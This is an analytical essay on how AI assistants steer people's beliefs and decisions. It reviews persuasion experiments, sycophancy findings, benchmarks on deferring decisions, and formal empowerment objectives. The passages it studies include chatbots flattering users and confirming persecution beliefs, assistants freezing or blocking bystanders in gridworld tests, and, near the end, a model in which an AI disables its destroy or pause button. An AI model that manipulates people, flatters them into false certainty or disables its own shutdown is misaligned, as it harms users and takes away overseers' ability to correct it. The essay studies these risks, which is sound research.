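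To tell nudges from boosts, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest taking the intervention away. If people go back to what they did before, it was probably a nudge, and if they don't, it was more likely a boost. This test works for defaults, but manipulators also want lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots caused shifts in moral judgement that lasted 14 days but weren't a gain in skill. So we have to rely mostly on consent and openness to tell boosts from steering.

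Boosts need an outside standard of good choosing, but often a modest one. There is a right way to read a percentage, and we can find it without imagining an ideal version of the woman, but there is no comparable right answer about how much she should care about herself at eighty. A helper that expects to disagree with her later also has a reason not to teach her, because teaching her would make her harder to steer.

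### Questions, rival advisers and fixed rules

The AI could wait for the woman to ask. Then she sets the order, and the AI can't lead her through a planned sequence. This relies very little on an idealized standard, because it starts from whatever she is curious about. But she can't ask about a conservation trust if she has never heard of one. If she asks for a list, the AI has to put something first. With 100 possible ends shown six at a time, she could see them all in 17 pages, but she may well stop early. If she would be content with any one of 10 of those ends, a random first page would include at least one of them 48% of the time, and could then settle the matter even though she was free to ask for more.

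If the woman had several independent advisers, no single one would control what she sees. Three advisers who each drew six ends at random would show her about 17 different ends on average. But if all three came from similar training and picked the same six, she would see only six and might take their agreement as evidence for those six. Sunstein and Thaler note that competition restrains a cafeteria that serves terrible food but leaves the director a lot of freedom where customers have no settled preferences, and the woman's advisers would have the same freedom.

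Rival advisers also bring a danger, because some may work for people who want her land. It is fairly easy to train a system to change her mind, because the change is easy to measure, but much harder to train one to defend her, because helping her think is much harder to define. This approach needs no view of what she ought to conclude, but somebody has to decide who may advise her. A rule that excludes the land agent's AI and admits the neighbour's relies on a view of which influences belong in good reflection.

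Designers could also fix the rules of presentation before the AI knows anything about her, for example by requiring a random order, or the best case for each option at equal length. Rules like these prevent the AI from choosing an order because of the conclusion it leads to, and from bringing out the letter when she wavers. But her conclusion depends on the order as much as before, so with a random order she may sell because of a coin toss. A designer who knows how people usually react can also steer a whole population by writing "costs first" into the rules, though requiring a random order prevents that too.

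Leaving the timing to chance relies on no idealized standard, but she might then be shown the accounts on the evening of the funeral, which would be unkind. A rule to wait a month after a death is better, though it relies on the view that people judge badly in fresh grief. Most people share that view, so the designers need far less agreement for it than for a full idealization procedure.

### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

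Instead of controlling how the AI presents things, designers could limit the total effect. Under a rule in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), the AI may not shift a person's preferences by more than a fixed amount in one step or by more than a fixed budget over the whole period:

shift in any one step ≤ δ_max, and the sum of all shifts ≤ B

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the woman would sell if she had to decide today, and the AI may shift that chance by at most, say, 5 percentage points a week and 20 points in total. The AI then couldn't raise the chance above 70% or lower it below 30%. This would prevent much of the slow drift in which she agrees to every step. But a good week in May might shift the chance by 30 points, and a rule that counted this shift would forbid the AI to offer her the week.

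The designers can avoid this by counting only the shift beyond a baseline of what would have happened otherwise. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the proper baseline depends on culture and stage of life. In teaching, it might be the influence of a human tutor. For the woman, it could be a conscientious solicitor, a talkative neighbour, or nobody at all, and each would allow the AI a different amount of influence. So this safeguard depends on a standard of normal influence that somebody has to defend. The safeguard also treats a shift towards something she will be glad of the same as a shift towards something she won't, unless the designers judge which is which.

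### Telling her, and asking her later

The AI could tell the woman what it is doing, but it would have to tell her more than the order it chose. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff point out that a person may see a default and still not understand how it affects her behavior, especially if the effect is counterintuitive. So a useful disclosure would be something like "people who visit in May before they see the accounts usually keep the farm". She could then discount her enthusiasm, or ask for the accounts first.

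This makes hidden steering much harder, but the warning doesn't let her work out what she would have thought after the other order. The warning is also part of what the AI supplies. Governments nudge people to pay their taxes by telling them that most people pay on time, and telling her that "people usually keep the farm" may likewise push her toward keeping it. If she would do the opposite of whatever the AI predicts, no prediction it gives her can be true. Disclosure requires little idealization, but the AI still has to decide which of its many small influences are worth mentioning, and that depends on what would matter to her.

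The remaining safeguard is to ask her afterwards whether she is glad. This catches influence that people come to resent, such as the lie about the flood bank once the ten owners hear of it, but it misses the most effective influence, which leaves people glad of it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The AI learns that it can satisfy her more easily by soothing her worries about her health, and she ends up eating badly and truly content. The later Alice endorses what the AI did, and Bob the conspiracy theorist is also grateful, but the Alice who asked for help would have been horrified.

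Requiring the earlier self's approval as well would protect Alice, but it would rule out the piano lessons that Bob dreaded and came to love. A better test might ask the woman a year later, after she has learned how the AI influenced her, heard the best case for the decision she didn't make, and spent some months away from the AI. These improved conditions for judging amount to an idealization procedure, although the actual woman goes through it and the AI doesn't have to model her conclusion. An AI that could predict her well enough might still foresee which orders would pass this test, and if both the farmer and the manager would pass, the AI would again have to choose between them.

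## How much do present AI systems steer the people they inform?

When researchers instruct present chatbots to persuade, the chatbots can move people's opinion of a policy by about 13 points out of 100 in 15 minutes. They also influence people without that instruction. This unintended influence matters more for the process-based approach, because an AI helping the woman with the farm decide for herself would not be trying to persuade her, but would still influence her through what it mentioned, what it put first and which words it offered her. Most experiments on either kind of influence concern political opinions, not decisions like hers.

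### When the aim is to persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who had strong incentives to persuade. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants took part in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI arguing for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

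The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than the neutral chat did, and they beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

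The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can give. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of such claims very closely predicted how far people's views moved (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect prediction). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

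This is awkward for the process-based approach because information is one of the main things it recommends giving people. An AI steering the woman towards selling and an AI only helping her understand her position could each send her 37 claims about soil, debt and the price of lamb. She would have trouble telling them apart from the messages, since they would differ mostly in which claims they left out.

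In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21p more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7p more. So the AI can affect what people do as well as what they say they think, though giving a few pence is a much smaller decision than whether to farm. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the methods that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. Instructing the AI to use information made it better at changing attitudes but no better at changing actions. An AI might therefore make the woman much keener on farming without making her much more likely to farm.

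Earlier experiments found smaller effects from shorter conversations. In one with more than 2,000 American voters, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). University of Washington researchers gave 299 Republicans and Democrats ChatGPT to use in two experiments on biased AI. The biased chatbots often tried to persuade people by reframing a topic (UW News, *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views*, 2025).

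*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. The chatbots seemed to convince people with moderate views who were open to other people's arguments, while people with more extreme views sometimes held their views more firmly afterward. The researchers call this finding exploratory. If it holds up, the people who reflect in the way that advocates of the process-based approach hope for are also the easiest to steer.

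### When nobody asked for persuasion

The experiment closest to ordinary use comes from Yale, where participants read summaries of historical events that popular chatbots had written in reply to simple questions. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), these summaries shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had intended them to. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, adds that this can happen even when the questions are neutral and the answers accurate. A short summary has to leave out most of the facts about an event, so a chatbot can probably shift readers' opinions just by which facts it includes.

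Chatbots also tend to lean the same way, and most of the larger ones lean slightly to the left on average, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026). A slight lean may hardly matter to one reader, but hundreds of millions of people talk to these systems every week, and a small influence on each can add up to a predictable change in the whole population.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) showed 278 people customer reviews and Amazon's AI summaries of products, and varied which came first and whether they were positive or negative. Order was the most important factor, because people's judgement stayed close to whatever they saw first. A later customer review could still overturn a first impression, but a later AI summary could not. Participants said they preferred the reviews, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

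The woman's choice between the accounts and a week in May is a much larger version of this. The effect of order could be much weaker for her, because she has a year, while a shopper spends a few minutes on a product she may not care about. It could also be stronger, because a spring on the farm might change what she values, which reading a summary doesn't do for a shopper. The experiment suggests that the AI should be careful about speaking first, and that she would do well to hear from people who have farmed the valley even if the AI has already told her what they think.

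Search engines now put AI summaries at the top of their results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), researchers showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four disputed topics, some with a summary and some without. People who saw a summary ended up closer to its position in their attitudes, intentions and policy support. The researchers chose whether each summary stressed benefits or harms, so the experiment measures how people respond to slanted summaries, not how slanted real summaries are.

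People also defer to an AI on questions they have just answered themselves. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

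In personal matters, present chatbots often steer by agreeing. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more than humans judging the same situations. Users preferred these chatbots and trusted them more, and they also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to patch up a quarrel. Such a chatbot steers the woman without aiming at any particular choice. If she tells it on the night of the funeral that she wants to get rid of the farm, it tells her that this is a healthy decision, and by the next morning she is surer of something she said only because she was upset.

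*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. In another experiment, few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. But present chatbots can usually produce a plausible justification, so this caution protects people better against badly justified advice than against wrong advice.

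### Ideas that arrive in a draft

Writing assistants suggest the next words as people type, so they affect people who haven't asked for an opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) started this line of research with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without it. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

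*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. The attitudes of those given a biased assistant again moved towards its position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is an eighth of the scale's range, roughly the same as the shift from 15 minutes of deliberate argument. It also reports that people moved even when they didn't accept the suggested text, that most didn't notice the bias, and that warning them about it made little difference. Particle.news summarizes other outlets' reporting, so its figures are less certain than the direction of the effect.

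The failure of the warnings is evidence against disclosure as a safeguard. But these warnings stated only that the AI might be biased or wrong. Nobody tested a more specific warning, such as one telling participants that people who use this assistant usually end up more opposed to the death penalty.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) examined how the influence works. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing among ideas an opinionated assistant had suggested, and they couldn't weigh the ones it had left out. This is close to the woman choosing from a menu of six ends when a hundred were possible, and it happened without any sophisticated prediction of what each writer would do. The researchers caution that their work is not strictly causal and applies most to assistants with a definite slant.

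The programmers in the coding study that compared two assistants had the opposite experience because they had usually decided what to write before the assistant appeared. Someone drafting an essay often works out what she thinks as she writes, so an assistant that finishes her sentences makes suggestions while her opinion is still forming.

### One and a half million conversations

Experiments show how AI systems can affect people in a set task. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic. Claude models read and classified the conversations, so no researcher saw them without permission.

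They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Measures of empowerment in bits depend instead on how much a person can affect or reach. A prisoner who sees his situation clearly and acts on what he cares about counts as empowered on this definition, although he can reach very little. Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS is disempowered only if she needed that skill to see the world accurately or act on her values.

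Sharma and colleagues also hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. This is very close to the process-based approach and has the same difficulty, because someone has to say which judgements are true to a person's values before anyone can call the others inauthentic. Transcripts don't usually show which judgements those are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which she handed her moral judgements or important personal actions over to the AI.

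Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. In about 1 in 300 conversations, the person seemed severely vulnerable, for example because of a bereavement or an illness on top of other troubles.

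These averages hide large differences between subjects, and the risk is highest where people are deciding how to live. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of the total.

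In some of the worst conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were dating, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them. In others, it confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them. Usually the person proposed the belief, Claude agreed emphatically, and the person built on the answer. Nearly all the people who left moral judgements to Claude had explicitly asked for a verdict, such as whether a partner was manipulative, and they rarely argued with it.

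For this reason, the figures measure deference more directly than steering. If the woman asked Claude what to do about the farm at every turn and did as it said, the classifier would flag the conversation even if the advice was excellent and she was glad of it. It would miss a conversation in which Claude answered one neutral question about land prices and its selection of facts made her more inclined to sell. The classifier is fairly rough. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a mild case rated moderate would still count as a match. The data also come from a single product.

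In a separate sample, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average conversation. This creates a bad incentive, because developers use people's ratings to train a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will like and guides the chatbot's training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model on 360 prompts chosen because they invite disempowering answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers did not much change how often the answers were disempowering.

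Companies now train assistants on ratings as well as on examples they generate from written statements of how an assistant should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The conversations from December 2025 show how far a developer's training had succeeded, which a statement of aims can't show.

In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

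### Testing whether an assistant leaves decisions to people

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested assistants directly instead of waiting for users to run into trouble. They define human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment, and they chose six behaviours that they think support it. For each one, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another language model scored the assistants' replies, starting from 10 points and taking some off for each listed fault. The averages for 25 models, as percentages of the full score, were:

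| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something crucial | Ask about it | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares about something odd, at a cost | Help on the user's terms | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in passing | Point it out | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks it to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | Leave the decision to the user | 39% |
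| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Guide without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Wants it as a partner or personal adviser | Decline and explain its limits | 33% |

Of the six behaviours tested, value manipulation is the closest to steering. The imaginary users had harmless but strange values, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicted with something like money. If the woman wanted to sell to a Mr Hannah for less than the market price because his name is a palindrome, an assistant would score well for helping her and badly for persuading her to take the higher offer. Anthropic's models had the best overall score across the six behaviours but the lowest on this one, at 25%. Meta's had the highest, at 56%.

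The developers ranked in almost the reverse order on deferring decisions, with Anthropic's models averaging 60%, Google's 43%, Meta's 30%, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%. The typical reply expressed hesitation but still made a recommendation. Sturgeon and colleagues note that xAI's Grok models scored high on the four behaviours that are mostly consistent with following instructions, but lower than any other developer's models on the two that most require resisting the user. This suggests that training a model to follow instructions protects users' unusual values but does little to stop users handing over their decisions.

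More capable models weren't reliably better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 Sonnet, a later model, scored 13%. So developers have produced such behaviour and then lost it or given it up. All these companies have since released newer models, and the scores are only weak evidence of how those behave.

To check the scoring, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. The language model's scores agreed moderately well with their average ratings (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), and better than individual people agreed with one another (0.32). People disagree a lot about what supports agency, which matters for anyone who wants to build a view of good reflection into an assistant. Someone who has thought about a decision for a year and wants a blunt recommendation may reasonably find an assistant unhelpful if it won't give one. Sturgeon and colleagues say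 developers should not treat the scores as a target. They also tested only single replies, so an assistant that respected the woman's decision in each reply could still gradually steer her over a hundred messages.

### When AI help leaves people to make up their own minds

Influence isn't always harmful, and some experiments try to improve how people think and talk together. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial in which one person in a divisive online conversation had an AI assistant that suggested how to word their next message. They could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. Their partners reported better conversations, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither side's policy positions changed. This is some evidence that an AI can help people discuss a question without moving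 them towards an answer, though this assistant helped with wording and didn't supply facts.

The best-known experiment of this kind tested the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. People wrote down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted statements that the group might share, another predicted how strongly each member would endorse them, and the drafts improved as members criticized them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, and that the AI took dissenting views into account instead of simply siding with the majority. *Habermolt* (2026) also describes it as outperforming human mediators. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the experiment involved 5,734 UK residents, and their views converged more than in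 discussions without a mediator.

Whether this convergence is a success depends on why it happened. The group may have found that they disagreed less than they thought, or a program that searched for statements people would endorse may have drawn them towards whatever was easiest to endorse. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports the objections that Habermas himself never argued for organizing discussion around consensus, and that the choice of what to optimize already expresses a view of what discussion is for. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) partly answers these objections by defining common ground as propositions that people accept for the sake of the conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. The AI could also show a group exactly where its members disagree and leave those disagreements to a vote.

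People may also not want an AI in this role. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a second study in which people were less willing to join a discussion that AI would help to run, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Mediation still takes participants' time, since they have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* proposes AI representatives that deliberate for participants. This would save a lot of effort, but a representative that argues for the woman and reports what she would have agreed to is acting on a model of her conclusions, which the process-based approach tries to avoid.

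An AI can also make people less sure of what they think. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 weakened political attitudes but failed to strengthen them. This could help people reflect better, or it could make them easier to sway. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, and another in which it talked people into them.

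### What remains months later

Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after the influence, but Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026. 5 to 10 months after discussing policies, 2,782 of them rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained after one month.

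So the effect of a single conversation mostly wears off. This is reassuring about opinions, which people can revise at any time, but much less so about decisions. If an AI makes the woman 13 points keener to sell and she signs the contract that week, she won't get the farm back when the effect fades. Many people also talk to the same assistant every day, and nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

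Whether an effect lasts also doesn't show whether it was good for the person. An opinion may return to where it started because the person saw through a weak argument or because they forgot a strong one. If the change lasts, they may have learned something, or they may never have noticed the influence, like the shoppers who underestimated how much the AI summaries affected them.

The best evidence about what people think afterwards comes from the conversations with Claude, and it shows that their reactions reveal little. Some people who had sent a partner or relative messages drafted by Claude came back full of regret, often complaining that "it wasn't me". They could compare the message with how they would have written it. Most people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had adopted or acted on such beliefs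 in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't fit the person's values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret what they did have little reason to return and tell the chatbot. The researchers found no case of distorted value judgements in that sample, but people whose values an AI has shifted may be especially unlikely to report it.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants they contacted again to rate the same policies on the same scale. The researchers could have learned more by also telling them that their conversation partner had been an AI instructed to change their minds, showing them the best case for the other side, and asking whether they were glad to have had the conversation.

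## What happens when people's choices conflict with each other or with the AI's objective?

An assistant that makes one person more able to get what she wants can make other people less able to get what they want. Suppose the woman's AI pays her tax bill and persuades the neighbour, the tenant and the conservation trust to keep their offers open for a year while she thinks. The young couple who hoped to buy a farm in the valley must also wait a year, though nobody asked them. They are *bystanders*, people an assistant affects while serving someone else.

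### How often helping one person harms another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often this happens when nobody intends it. They used effective empowerment, the influence that a person's actual actions have on what happens later, and added it up over a whole episode. Then they compared an assistant they had trained with one that acted at random:

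loss to the bystander = his total empowerment with the random assistant − his total empowerment with the trained assistant

If the loss is above zero, the trained assistant has *disempowered* the bystander. This can happen even if he could still end up in all the same places, because he loses influence if the assistant decides which one.

The test took place on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked towards a goal by the shortest route and got a new goal on reaching it. Boxes blocked their way, and only the assistant could move them. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. The bystander counted for nothing in either objective. He lost empowerment in this share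 of layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment objective | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are far too large for that. Any loss counts toward the percentages, however small, so an assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to hinder him would score about 50%. Several of the figures are close to that, and the clearest sign of harm is the 96%. The random assistant is also a weak baseline in the last row, because it presumably freezes the bystander now and then. A comparison with no assistant might look worse.

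Yang and colleagues looked at what went wrong in some of the worst layouts. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode while he kept trying to reach it. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it until the user came that way. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner, trapped behind a box. The assistant could have freed him at any moment but had no reason to, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when he tried to move near the user.

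Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant following the user's inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing him. The empowerment assistant calculates the user's influence as if the bystander moved at random, so the calculation already allows for him getting in the way. If this is right, the empowerment assistant's better record depends partly on its crude model of the bystander, and an assistant that could predict him accurately might do better by freezing him.

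They also prove a condition for harm that follows almost directly from adding up the bystander's gains and losses. Suppose he loses at least 0.2 bits each time the assistant helps the user at his expense, and the trained assistant does this ten more times than the random one would. He then loses at least 2 bits from the extra actions, and is worse off overall unless he gains more than 2 bits from everything else the assistant does. So the harm depends on how often the assistant takes such opportunities, as well as on whether the layout offers them.

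One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this, weighting the user and bystander equally, in 110 other layouts where reaching the goal counted only after a person had fetched a key. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective increased his empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached his goals more often, but the user reached hers significantly less often.

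This seems fair if the two people count equally. But the user may have paid for the assistant, and people expect a lawyer they hire to be on their side. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics doesn't determine how much weight each person should get. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each of them could do. The simulated bystander never complained or changed his behaviour, whereas the young couple could at least write to the woman.

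### Adding up many people's power

An AI that serves a whole valley has no single user, so somebody has to decide how to combine everyone's power into one score. Heitzig and Potham use

combined power = −log₂ (2^(−ξ × first person's power) + 2^(−ξ × second person's power) + …)

with one term for each person. The term is large for someone with little power and shrinks towards zero as her power grows. A large sum means a low score, so the AI usually gains most by helping the people with the least power. The number ξ sets how strongly it favours them.

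If eight people can each bring about either of two outcomes with certainty, each has 1 bit of power. At ξ = 3, each adds 2⁻³, or 1/8, to the sum, so the sum is 1 and the score is 0. If the AI takes away one man's choice, his power falls to 0 bits and his term rises to 2⁰, or 1. The other seven terms stay above zero however much power those people gain, so the sum stays above 1 and the score stays below 0, and their gains can't make up for his loss. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in general, this protection holds against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each.

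It weakens quickly when more people stand to gain. With eight others, the sum starts at 9/8, and the AI comes out ahead if each of them goes from two sure options to more than four. At ξ = 3, the gain that each of the others needs is:

| Others who start with 1 bit | Gain each needs to outweigh one man's last bit |
|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | No gain is enough |
| 8 | More than 1 bit |
| 100 | More than 0.035 bits |
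| 1,000,000 | More than 0.0000034 bits |

Heitzig and Potham connect the idea with minimal individual rights, but a right is weak if it gives way when a million people each gain an imperceptible amount. To protect one person's last bit against gains to everybody alive, ξ would have to be about 33, and the AI would then hardly respond to anyone except the worst off. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version sets ξ to 1, which protects that person only against a gain to one other person. When people are further from their last bit, this setting allows ordinary trade-offs. The AI can make up for taking one of somebody's 100 options by giving two more to another person who has 100, or five more to a person who has 200.

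Nobody seems to have tested the combined score on people who want different things. The 2025 experiment had only one person in the grid. Its results were encouraging, since in all five training runs the AI fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go.

### The moral judgments in the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions, and several of these are moral judgments:

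| Condition | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Only the amount of power each individual has matters | How he got it, and whether he deserves it |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who has which amount | Loyalty to one's own user, family or country |
| Independence | Someone with the same power in two situations has no effect on which ranks higher | How far she has fallen behind the others |
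| Disempowerment focus | Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing | Any claim of the very powerful to more |
| Inequality aversion | Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement | The view that only the total matters |

A court may restrict a man's options because of what he has done, but an AI with this objective could do so only because of what he would otherwise do next. The objective is averse to inequality in power, which isn't the same as inequality in resources. If each extra hour of a contractor's time adds the same number of bits of power for either of two farmers, the AI splits the hours equally. But if neither can do anything useful with less than a full week, it may give one of them the whole week.

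Anonymity means that the AI doesn't favor any particular user. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the AI serves its own user but may not do anything that would reduce combined power in the long run, roughly as a lawyer is expected to take her client's side within the law. But the limit protects only combined power, so the young couple could still lose their farm if somebody worse off gained enough.

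The score also depends on which people are counted. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human, and a simple calculation shows how serious these could be. Each additional person adds a term to the sum, which lowers the score unless that person's power is infinite. At ξ = 1, eight people with 3 bits each score 0, and nine people with 3 bits each score −0.17. Everyone has the same power in both groups, but the AI would choose the group of eight.

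If the designers took the dead off the list of people the score counts, the score would rise whenever a powerless person died. They could keep the dead on the list with 0 bits, so that a death counts as badly as complete powerlessness, but they would then need a rule for people who don't exist yet. If they listed every possible child with 0 bits, the AI would have a very strong reason to bring them all into existence. And if software copies of people count, a man could attract most of the AI's help to his household by making a thousand copies of himself and leaving them with nothing.

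The AI isn't on the list, so the score places no direct limit on its power. Heitzig and Potham point out that an AI doing research could tell people everything it found and still gain more power than they did, because only the AI could understand some of the findings. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power also grows, but the AI's larger gain matters a lot to anyone who may later want to overrule it.

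### Asking, promising and being switched off

Heitzig and Potham's AI asks for confirmation once if a person misspeaks one time in ten, and by the same formula it asks twice if she misspeaks three times in ten. But if she misspeaks 49 times in 100, it obeys at once, because asking again would take up her time and hardly make her orders more reliable. So the AI may obey promptly either because her orders are reliable or because asking again would hardly help.

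Heitzig and Potham also consider one person who plans perfectly but doesn't know what the AI will do. They prove that the AI never does worse, and usually does better, by binding itself in advance to do exactly what it would have done anyway. If it was always going to pay the woman's income whether or not she sold, it gives up nothing by making a binding promise, and she can make plans she couldn't otherwise have risked. The result doesn't cover several people, where a promise to one may harm another. For example, an AI that promised to keep the farm's value up would be committing itself to act against the couple's interests.

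The conflict is sharper when somebody wants to stop the AI. Heitzig and Potham imagine an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. For most parameter values, it leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. A working button gives the person one more choice, worth 1 bit, but she loses the AI's help while it is paused, and permanently if she destroys it.

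The result depends on how helpful the AI thinks it is. Let d be the number of bits that its help adds to her power, and p the chance that she wants it paused in any one period. Leaving out a discount factor close to 1, Heitzig and Potham find that for a person with many bits the AI leaves the pause button working if

p × d < 1

Their derivation seems to contain a slip, because it uses a power of the number of bits where their objective has 2 raised to minus that number. With the settings for inequality between people and over time both at 1, the objective as they define it gives

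p × (2^d − 1) < 1

The two rules differ greatly for a very helpful AI:

| What its help adds | Leaves the pause button on, by their rule | Leaves it on, by the objective as defined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Always | Always |
| 3 bits | If p is below 33% | If p is below 14% |
| 10 bits | If p is below 10% | If p is below 0.1% |

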